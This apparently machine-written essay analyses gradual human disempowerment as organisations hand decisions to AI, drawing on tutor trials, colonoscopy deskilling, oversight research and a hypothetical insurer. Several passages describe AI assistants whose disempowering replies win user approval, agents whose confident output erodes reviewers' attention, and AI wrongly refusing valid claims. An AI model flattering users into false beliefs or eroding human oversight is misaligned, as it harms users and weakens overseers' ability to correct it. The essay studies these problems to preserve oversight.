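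Severe cases are rare, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Users were seldom passive; they asked the AI whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer.

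Sharma and colleagues then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that judged its assistant by user approval would therefore have counted them among its better conversations.

The pattern partly reversed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, then written that it "wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases ended relationships or confronted people because of them, still gave above-average approval, apparently unaware that anything had gone wrong.

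The drop in approval is weaker evidence than it seems that approval was measured too early, while users were still pleased and before they came to regret the conversation. Raters identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The group would leave out users who acted on the AI's advice and were glad of it, as well as those who regretted it but never came back to say so. The above-average approval for conversations at risk does not depend on this way of choosing cases.

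High approval for risky conversations would matter more if companies trained AI to produce more of them. Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and let the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from did not much change the share of disempowering replies it chose. Developers had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so the test did not isolate the effect of aiming at approval. The result suggests that such training does not reliably reduce disempowering replies, but it provides no evidence that the training increases them.

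Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have sent fewer ratings about basic errors as the AI made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of the research's other limits. It covers one company's consumer product, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. A rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less disempowering reply. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also allow that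 users' approval may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. If people would still want to defer after thinking it over, the unmeasured loss is smaller than it looks.

### What trials of AI tutors measured

Education allows a more direct test, because a student who has practised with AI can sit an exam without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than other students but did worse in later exams taken without it. A school that counted solved problems would have judged unrestricted access a success. Students with a version that only offered guidance avoided the harm, so the right response was to change the tutor rather than abandon AI tutoring.

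Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found a milder gap in a trial with a delayed test. AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. Requiring students to reach a mastery target led more of them to answer three questions in a row correctly, but did not by itself improve their scores on the delayed test. Combining AI help with the mastery target gave the most encouraging results, but these were only marginally significant.

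The larger trials reported in 2026 reached different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, whose teachers built half of their maths lessons around Google's AI for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong at maths gained most. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests, so Google could not choose questions that suited its product.

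Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students practised on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. The students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as students gain from the same website without AI. The number of students reached would have been a misleading measure, because 96 per cent tried the tutor but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

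Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned the instructors of 2,379 students at a large US university to offer an AI tutor or not. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online coursework by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 and less certain. Homework scores did not rise, so this is not an example of a proxy improving while learning declined. The university could detect the harm from its ordinary records, but only by comparing classes that had the tutor with classes that did not.

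Other trials were more favourable. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, with 7,200 students. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones and found equal gains on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The final test used questions that neither kind of tutor had seen.

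The differences may have arisen because teachers planned how students would use the AI in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, whereas in Tennessee students mostly had to ask for help themselves. But instructors in the trial by Liu and colleagues also chose the tutor's materials and teaching mode, so such planning can't be the whole explanation. The alternatives to AI also differed, and qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone.

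Even a good exam does not measure everything. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial that gave an AI assistant to teachers instead of students. These teachers' students felt less motivated to learn, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. A school that recorded only the hours its teachers saved would have missed both effects.

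### Measuring what was left out

If the directors are ranking steps by an incomplete measure, they need a more complete one rather than a new theory of betterness. A tax or an agreement with other insurers would not reveal what they had overlooked.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly. The table groups some of their indicators and gives an obvious weakness of each group.

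| Area | What to track | What the figures could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output, counted apart from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises | People may sign off on decisions they cannot judge |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are | People may publish an AI's ideas as their own |
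| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's part in legal processes, policy and security; how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Many laws were already too complex for most citizens |

Kulveit and colleagues admit that such measures are hard to build, because many of these systems have no outside standard to be compared with. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them. Not every handover is a loss that matters. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

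An insurer could record how long a refused claimant takes to reach a person with the power to reverse the decision, and how often that person reverses it. It could also add test claims with known answers to the system each month, including some that the AI has wrongly refused, and see whether anyone catches the errors. These checks would test whether people still have influence, not just whether they are still present, as a count of human signatures does.

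The directors should also compare each position with the start, as in Voorhoeve and Binmore's method. Suppose that, in the ten-step example, auditors cannot detect an unmeasured loss of less than 6 points. If they compare each position with the one before it, they first notice a loss at step 6, after the company has passed its peak. If they compare each position with position 0, they notice a loss at position 3, where the first three losses total 6. If they audited again at positions 4 and 5, they would find total losses of 10 and 15 against measured gains of 16 and 20, so they could see that the fifth step had made things worse.

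Position 0 no longer exists by then, so the auditors need a substitute for it. The company could send a small random share of claims to adjusters who decide them in the old way, and compare the results. The university trial made a similar comparison by keeping some classes without the tutor. Old records are a poorer substitute, since claims and customers change over the years.

Some results can only be measured later. A year after a refusal, the insurer could ask an independent assessor whether the claim should have succeeded, and ask the claimant what happened next. Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend interviewing users, following them over several conversations and training AI on longer-term results instead of immediate satisfaction. Google and Fab AI expect quick trials like theirs to complement longer research rather than replace it. If the insurer waited a year after every step,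 its ten steps would take a decade. It could reasonably move faster on step 1, where a mistake would do little harm, than on step 8.

### When the new measures become targets

Goodhart's law applies to the new measures too. If a regulator requires a person to read every refusal, an insurer can employ someone to click through 400 files an hour. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of response, because limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and the more is given up, the more companies gain by evading the limits. Christiano's scenario takes the objection further, because people in it keep replacing failed measures until they no longer can.

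No indicator will keep its meaning under unlimited pressure, as the objection says, but the pressure depends on how an organisation uses the indicator. An insurer that pays bonuses for successful human reviews gives its staff a reason to manufacture them. It could instead attach no reward to the figure and use it only to decide when to investigate. It can also change the test claims every month, keep them secret from the vendor, and have outsiders choose them, as Google did with its maths tests. Staff who do not know which claims are tests can do well only by handling all of them properly.

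Stopping early also helps. A system pushed to raise a score will usually find the real improvements first if they are the easiest, and turn to long appeal forms when those run out. Directors who want the highest possible score therefore take more risk than directors who decide in advance what speed is good enough. In the ten-step example, a company that stopped once it had gained 16 measured points would finish at position 4, without having measured what it was losing. The directors would need some luck to choose 16, but even a target of 24 would leave the company better off than at the start.

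These precautions work best while people can still understand what they are auditing. If the insurer's AI is much more capable than its auditors, and they rely on another AI to choose the tests and interpret the results, the problem Christiano described recurs in the audit itself. This is a good reason to build the measures before position 10, where the AI also revises the standards for a good decision. A company that discovers its mistake later may know which position was best but be unable to return to it because it has no adjusters left.

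## Steps that give up the ability to turn back

The insurer's directors could measure everything that matters about two positions and still choose the wrong one if they compare them as though both were permanent. The company can keep its adjusters this year and still hand their work to AI next year, but if it dismisses them, it may be unable to get them back. Treating both positions as permanent overlooks the advantage of deciding later, when the directors will know more.

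This advantage is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open, beyond the value of what one would choose today. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced a version of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land. People who preserve a valley today can still build on it in ten years, but once they build, they cannot get the valley back. Anyone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will therefore build too readily, even if they are indifferent to risk.

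### Deciding now or deciding later

Suppose the insurer must choose now whether to let AI decide its claims, and will learn later how well this works. Delegating gains 1 unit now and later proves to be worth either +5 (probability 0.6) or −6 (probability 0.4). Keeping the adjusters is worth 0 in both periods.

| Choice | Now | Later, if AI works well (0.6) | Later, if it works badly (0.4) | Expected total |
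|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate now, with no way back | 1 | 5 | −6 | 1.6 |
| Wait, then choose | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Delegate now, and go back for a cost of 1 if need be | 1 | 5 | −1 | 3.6 |

If delegating can't be reversed, it is worth 1 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.6. That is better than never delegating, so directors who treat both positions as permanent will delegate. But they could wait and delegate only if the AI turns out to work well, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3.0.

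To find the option value, suppose the directors keep the adjusters for now but must decide today what to do later. They would choose to delegate later, since that is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 on average. If they can instead decide once they know more, they can expect 3.0. The option value is the difference, 2.4, which the first comparison left out. Delegating now gains 1 but gives up 2.4, so it is 1.4 worse than waiting.

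This mistake can look like a betterness cycle because "keeping the adjusters" has two meanings. When the directors judge that delegating is better than keeping the adjusters (1.6 against 0), they mean keeping them for ever. When they later judge that keeping the adjusters would have been better than delegating (3.0 against 1.6), they mean keeping them until the results are in. The three outcomes are worth 3.0, 1.6 and 0, and their order is transitive.

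Delegating now is sometimes better than waiting. If it gained 3 immediately instead of 1, perhaps because badly injured claimants would get their money months sooner, it would be worth 3.6 even with no way back. Delegating now could also be better if the directors were more confident in the AI. With no way back, delegating beats never delegating once the chance of success exceeds 5 in 11 (about 45 per cent), but it beats waiting only once that chance exceeds 5 in 6 (about 83 per cent). Directors whose confidence lies between those figures will delegate too early if they assume that not delegating is also permanent.

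For waiting to have option value, the directors must also learn something from it. If they can find out how the AI performs only by using it, they will know no more after a year's delay, and the option value is zero.

The last row of the table covers the case where the company can turn back. The *reversal cost* is the cost of returning to the position before a delegation step, including rebuilding lost skill. The company pays it only if the AI works badly, so with a reversal cost of c, delegating now is worth 4 − 0.4c. At a cost of 1 this is 3.6, which is more than waiting is worth. The two are equal when c is 2.5, so directors should delegate now if they know that reversal would cost less than that, and wait if it would cost more.

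### How reversal costs build up

A board can approve each step because it would be easy to undo, yet end up with a series of steps that is too costly to undo. Suppose the example above describes the whole move from position 0 to position 10, and each step adds 0.4 to the cost of going back. At every meeting, the step under discussion looks easy to reverse. But reversing all ten costs 4, so the whole move is worth 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.4, less than the 3.0 from waiting.

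Adding up the costs in this way probably underestimates the cost of reversal, because later steps can make earlier ones harder to undo. To bring back human appeals after step 8, the insurer needs managers who can recognise a bad decision. Managers learn this by working as adjusters, but step 7 took away the adjusters' remaining work. Other parts of the business also come to depend on the AI. The insurer may promise to pay within a day, set its premiums to match its lower costs, and stop updating the software that adjusters used. Reversal would then mean breaking that promise and raising premiums as well as hiring people.

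Staff are much easier to replace while a few of them remain. Suppose the insurer needs 30 adjusters, and each experienced adjuster can train four recruits a year, who can then train others, so the number of adjusters can grow fivefold each year. The insurer can get back to 30 within one year if ten adjusters remain, two years if three remain, and three years if one remains. If none remain, it has to hire from its rivals, who may have dismissed their adjusters too. The last few departures therefore do far more harm than the first twenty, although each saves the same salary.

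*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar threshold in governments. Each crisis uses up money and expert staff that long-term work needs. Once an institution has lost enough of them, rebuilding competes for funds with AI systems that already do the work, and officials who respond sensibly to their budgets never choose to rebuild. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These timescales depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not forecasts, but the threshold is plausible for the same reason as in the training example.

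*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who have handed many decisions to an AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it, or revise the whole arrangement through their institutions. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. For the insurer, whether anyone could take decisions back from the AI therefore matters more than how many it makes.

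### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they hand over to AI comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

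In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the same doctors found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, so they did no better with it than before it arrived.

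If the AI caused the fall in detection, a hospital that switched it off would not immediately return to its old detection rate. But the study compared two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see other patients, so the doctors may not have been busier, and the mix of patients could have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably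 remained. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. That would make turning back easier, because people can probably recover a habit faster than a skill.

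Later research gives some support to the milder reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

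| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were tested without AI while still using it on other days. The Norwegian results are also limited, because the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

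Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half of the examination rooms at one Japanese hospital. Over three years, they found no decline in how often doctors detected adenomas without it (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The adenoma rate counts tiny and dangerous growths equally, so it could hold steady while doctors get worse at finding the dangerous ones.

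Concern about lost skill is much more common than evidence of it. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians worried about losing skills through reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this loss in only one study, the Polish one. But the studies that found no loss are only limited reassurance for the insurer, because all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, with AI marking the screen. By position 7, the insurer's adjusters have stopped deciding claims, and none of these studies shows how well people do a job after several years away from it.

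### Overseers who get out of practice

The insurer might hope to keep the ability to turn back by employing people to supervise the AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the skills that supervisors need. These agents carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. They produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so people begin to approve requests without paying close attention. Supervisors also stop doing the underlying work, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something is wrong. New staff may never learn the work.

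Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation* in 1983. The more an automatic system can do, the less prepared its operators are for the rare emergencies when they must take over.

Mitchell and colleagues think the harm could also spread to the agents. If a company trains its agents on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write more that way. The reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. This feedback loop is a possibility they raise but have not measured. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of which relies on users' own accounts of losing concentration.

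They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it is still working. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

Poor supervision matters even if the company could turn back cheaply, because it will do so only if someone notices the AI is working badly. Suppose reversal costs 1 but the supervisors recognise a bad result only half the time. Delegating now is then worth 1 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.6, so the directors should wait.

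### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have replaced people with AI and then changed their minds, including two described in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026). Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools did worse than expected.

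Ford still uses AI and credits it, along with its engineers, for recent improvements in quality. In *The Work AI Handed Back*, Illingworth (2026) quotes a Ford vice president as saying the company had "mistakenly" expected good results just from introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. Some of the 350 were former employees, so Ford could still find people who knew the work.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), some studies found that roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure combines companies that rehired workers with companies that only regretted replacing them.

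Returning workers may also want better terms, which would add to the reversal cost. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports a survey of 2,036 British and American workers by SHL, a company that sells tests to employers. Nearly one in five of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. Of the returning workers, 51 per cent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent wanted assurances about their future security, and 40 per cent wanted to know exactly how the company would use AI in their job.

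Bringing people back does not prove that a company was wrong to delegate. With a reversal cost of 1, the insurer does best to delegate at once, even though it has a 40 per cent chance of having to turn back. Klarna and Ford show that reversal can be affordable, but they are a poor guide to what it would cost after ten or twenty years, when former staff have retired and other employers have stopped training people. We are also more likely to hear about companies that turned back than about companies that found they couldn't.

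### Keeping a way back open

If the directors can learn about the AI only by using it, they can begin with a small share of their claims. Suppose they try it on a tenth of the claims and learn as much as they would from full delegation. Even if they could never take that tenth back, the trial would be worth 0.1 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.86, compared with 1.6 for delegating everything with no way back. The trial has to include difficult claims, because success with broken windscreens is weak evidence of how the AI would handle serious injuries. The trial also cannot reveal harm that appears only when the last adjusters leave.

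A delegation step normally stays in force until someone proposes to undo it. If the board's approval instead expires after a year, someone has to make the case for renewing it, using the results so far. This works only if people are ready to take over deciding claims on the day the approval expires. Otherwise, the board will renew it whatever the results.

The insurer therefore needs staff to fall back on, and they need to practise the work. A company can send a random share of claims to adjusters to find out whether the AI is doing better than people, and those claims would also keep the adjusters in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend working regularly without AI, moving staff between assisted and unassisted tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's.

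Doctors have made similar proposals. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. They see nothing wrong with doctors practising a task less and attending to other things once AI does the task reliably, but they consider this unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need if the AI were unavailable or misleading. An insurer could switch its AI off for one day each quarter and record how many claims its staff decide and how many they get right. How much practice people need is still an open question, so the insurer would have to use these results to decide how much practice to schedule.

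Laws can require every company to keep the ability to turn back, which helps when competitors would undercut any company that paid to keep it alone. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard, which according to Mitchell and colleagues includes the ability to intervene and to reverse or override a system's output. An insurer might meet such a duty with a few people who can overrule any refusal, yet have too few people to decide thousands of claims a week if it switched the system off.

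Rules on exit plans come closer to what the insurer needs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, as adopted in 2022, required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. The plans had to allow a firm to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house. But an insurer that moved from one AI vendor to another would still have no adjusters. To protect human decision-making, a law would have to require the insurer to show in regular tests that its own people could take over a given share of claims within a given time.

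### Paying for people the company may never need

Spare adjusters cost money every year, and if the AI works well the company may never need them. The two-period example puts a limit on what they are worth. Suppose the company can reverse the handover at a cost of 1 if it keeps spare adjusters as a fallback, and can't reverse it otherwise. The fallback then raises the value of delegating now from 1.6 to 3.6, so the company should pay up to 2 for it if the alternative is delegating without one. If the company can instead keep all its adjusters and wait until it knows more, which is worth 3.0, it should pay no more than 0.6 for the fallback.

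Adjusters kept as a fallback can still decide claims. If the insurer leaves them a tenth of its claims, it gives up roughly a tenth of the savings. Three of the original 30 adjusters could do this work and, at the training rate in the earlier example, rebuild the full staff in two years. That might be too long for people waiting for money after a serious injury, so the insurer could keep more adjusters for those claims than for broken windscreens.

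A fallback can also become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Similarly, the directors might become 95 per cent sure that the AI works well. A fallback that reduces the loss from failure from 6 to 1 is then worth only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and they could reasonably give it up if keeping it meant a loss of more than 0.25.

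The surgeons could safely give up an old skill because they had learned another way to deal with the same emergencies. The insurer's directors should ask what would replace their adjusters if the AI began to refuse valid claims, and why they are 95 per cent sure that it would not. If they are relying on results that experienced people have checked, they have a good reason to stop paying for the fallback, but if they are relying on the AI's own reports, they need the adjusters to check them.

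## How to tell which explanation fits

The insurer's directors approved ten delegation steps and now regret the result. Asking five questions in order can help them find out why. At each question, they correct one part of how they judged the steps and keep that correction for the questions that follow.

| Question | Answer that points to an ordinary explanation | Answer that leaves genuine intransitivity possible |
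|---|---|---|
| Is the end worse, and by whose standard? | It is not worse, or only people who never approved the steps think so | The same person, with the same values, approves every step and judges the end worse |
| Would each step still look better if one owner bore all its effects? | No: the delegators gained at other people's expense | Yes |
| Would each step still look better if everything that matters counted and position 0 were part of the comparison? | No: the directors relied on an efficiency proxy or overlooked small losses | Yes, even after they have seen the total loss |
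| Would the sequence still end badly if every step could be undone for free? | No: they would return to the best position and stay there | Yes: they would return, and then judge the same ten steps to be improvements again |
| With all positions in view, do they settle on a ranking? | Yes, or they find some pairs that they cannot rank | No: they still find each position worse than some other |

Only a case that gives the right-hand answer to all five questions is a candidate for genuine intransitivity.

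### Is the end worse, and by whose standard?

The directors should first find out who thinks position 10 is worse than position 0. If claimants think so and the directors don't, the two groups disagree, and nobody holds all the judgments that make up the cycle. The same is true if a new board regrets what an old board approved. Each director could privately write down a verdict on each of the ten steps and one on the whole change, using the values they hold today. Only those who approve every step but reject the whole change need to go on.

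Some directors may decide that the end is not worse, and some people take the same view of gradual disempowerment. They compare humanity to the aristocracy, which lost much of its power as industry grew. Aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people became better off. People who no longer did the work or made the decisions might likewise live on the land, businesses and shares they owned. If AI systems had interests that mattered morally, a world in which they flourished could also be better, even if people had less say in it.

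This argument depends on the law continuing to protect people who have lost their power. Its supporters point out that the law already protects individuals, even though any individual is helpless against everyone else combined. But those other people want the same protection, and governments need them as workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People would also own a shrinking share of the world if AI systems managed their own capital better than people managed theirs. The optimists could still be right, and someone who counts the interests of AI systems could welcome an outcome that someone else rejects without either of them being inconsistent.

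Others doubt that societies would ever reach such an end. Jedlička expects conflict to interrupt the sequence, as it did when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and when the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than those workers did. Countries also start from different conditions. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls its economy. People may even react before the change arrives, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

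This history is better evidence that handovers to AI will proceed unevenly than that they will end somewhere different. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. But if resistance holds a country at the equivalent of position 5, its people should compare position 5 with position 0, and they may find they are better off at 5.

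Position 0 may also have been worse than people remember. If institutions already served a rich minority before AI arrived, most people lose less when their influence over those institutions ends, although they also lose a means of reforming them. The directors should describe position 0 as it was, including its backlog and inconsistent decisions.

### Would each step still look better if one owner bore all its effects?

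For this question, the directors keep the measures they already use and change only who bears the results. They list everyone a step affects, estimate what each gains or loses, and imagine a single owner who receives the total. In the market of 100 insurers, the handovers no longer look like improvements to this owner, because each saving of 3 comes with a loss of 5.

The imaginary owner must bear everyone's losses, including the claimants', because even a merger of all 100 insurers could gain at its claimants' expense.

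Some real companies come close to having such an owner. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so when it refuses a valid claim, the savings go to a group that includes the person who bears the loss. If mutuals stop at position 5 while shareholder-owned insurers continue to position 10, conflicting interests are a likely explanation. If both kinds of company take the same steps, conflicting interests look less important. The comparison is imperfect because mutuals must also compete on price.

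Competition may explain why a company took a step but not why the result is worse. An insurer might let AI decide routine claims only because its rivals did, and the imaginary owner might still be glad of the change.

### Would it still look better if everything counted?

This question involves two changes, and the directors will learn more if they make them one at a time. First they add whatever their reports left out to the comparison, while still comparing each position with the one before it. If a step no longer looks better, they had relied on an efficiency proxy.

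They then compare every position with position 0. Position 10 will compare badly because the directors have already judged it worse, so that result alone doesn't show which explanation fits. They need to check whether seeing the total loss makes them withdraw their approval of any step. A director who approved 95 small cuts in human review might see that 38 people a week now lose money and decide that no single cut was worth its saving. In that case, the mistake was to disregard the small losses.

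A director who accepts Temkin's comparative view may refuse to withdraw anything, but should be able to state the rule by which the weight of a loss changes from one comparison to another. The board could apply that rule to another series of steps, such as handing over the pricing of policies. If the director drops the rule once they dislike its result, it was probably an excuse for approvals already given.

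The directors could also bias the result, perhaps without meaning to. Someone who dislikes position 10 can keep adding unmeasured losses until some step looks bad, and someone who likes it can leave them out. The board should therefore agree on the list of what matters before applying it to any step.

### Would it still end badly if going back were free?

Suppose the directors could restore any earlier position at no cost, including its staff, skills and software. If they would return to the best position and stay there, the sequence ended badly because they had given up the ability to go back.

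If all 100 insurers have delegated, none of them will press the button alone, because any insurer that did would lose by it. Directors who see only the monthly reports won't press it either, since the reports make position 10 look like the best so far. The question about the button therefore has to come after the ones about ownership and measurement. Otherwise the directors might take their reluctance to go back as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

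If betterness formed a cycle, the directors would go back to position 0 and make the same ten judgments again, this time knowing where the steps led. Directors who had made a mistake would reject the step they had misjudged. We need to ask what the directors judge to be better, not what they would do, because even someone who believes in cycles may decline to take the steps again.

### Do they settle on a ranking when they see every position?

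Eleven positions make 55 pairs. Each director reads a full description of every position and then judges the pairs in a scrambled order, answering "better", "worse", "exactly as good" or "cannot say". Asking for a ranking straight away would hide any cycle.

Some cycles will be accidents. If a person compares three positions by tossing a coin for each pair, the answers will form a cycle one time in four. With 55 pairs, coin tosses will almost always produce at least one cycle. The directors should therefore repeat the exercise a few weeks later and ignore any cycle that does not come back. If one does, someone should point out the conflict and ask whether the director wants to change an answer.

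If the director changes an answer and still holds the new ranking a month later, the original answer was an error. If only the "cannot say" answers prevent a ranking, some positions are on a par and there is no cycle. If the director understands the conflict and still judges each position worse than some other position, the answers to the five questions do not explain the cycle away.

Even then, the case is only a candidate for intransitive betterness. The director may be stubborn, or may have misunderstood what one of the positions would be like. The evidence would be stronger if several directors independently ranked the positions in the same cycle, and if neither believers in transitivity nor sceptics could talk them out of it.

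### When several causes act together

Asking the questions separately could clear two explanations that are both partly right. Suppose step 8 has the following effects, and the insurer's reports include only the first column:

| | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the insurer | +3 | −2 |
| Effect on everyone else | −1 | −4 |

The reports show a gain of 3 for the insurer. The step would still gain 2 if one owner bore all the measured effects, and 1 if the insurer counted every effect on itself but ignored effects on others. With both corrections, the step loses 4. A director who made the corrections one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither conflicting interests nor poor measurement was to blame.

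The order of the questions also affects how much of the loss is attributed to each explanation. If the directors correct for ownership first, that lowers the result by 1 point, and counting everything lowers it by another 6. If they count everything first, that lowers the result by 2 points, and correcting for ownership lowers it by another 5. The split changes because 4 points of the loss fall on other people and are also measured by nobody. Both explanations account for those 4 points, and no test can divide them between the two.

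One cause can also hide another. When the last experienced adjusters leave, the insurer can no longer reverse the handover, and it also loses the people who could have recognised a wrongful refusal. Its reports may then look excellent, and the directors could spend years improving their measures without realising that an irreversible step had caused those measures to fail.

A more basic limit is that all the tests depend on things that did not happen. No insurer can rerun its history with a different owner or with the option to reverse its steps for free. The directors have to estimate what would have happened, and those who approved the steps have a reason to make estimates that favour those steps. Randomised trials and comparisons between companies can replace some of this guesswork, as research on programmers has done.

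### Programmers and coding agents

Programmers have gone from writing code themselves to handing whole tasks to AI agents, and some now run several agents at once. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, has measured how this shift affects how long programmers' work takes.

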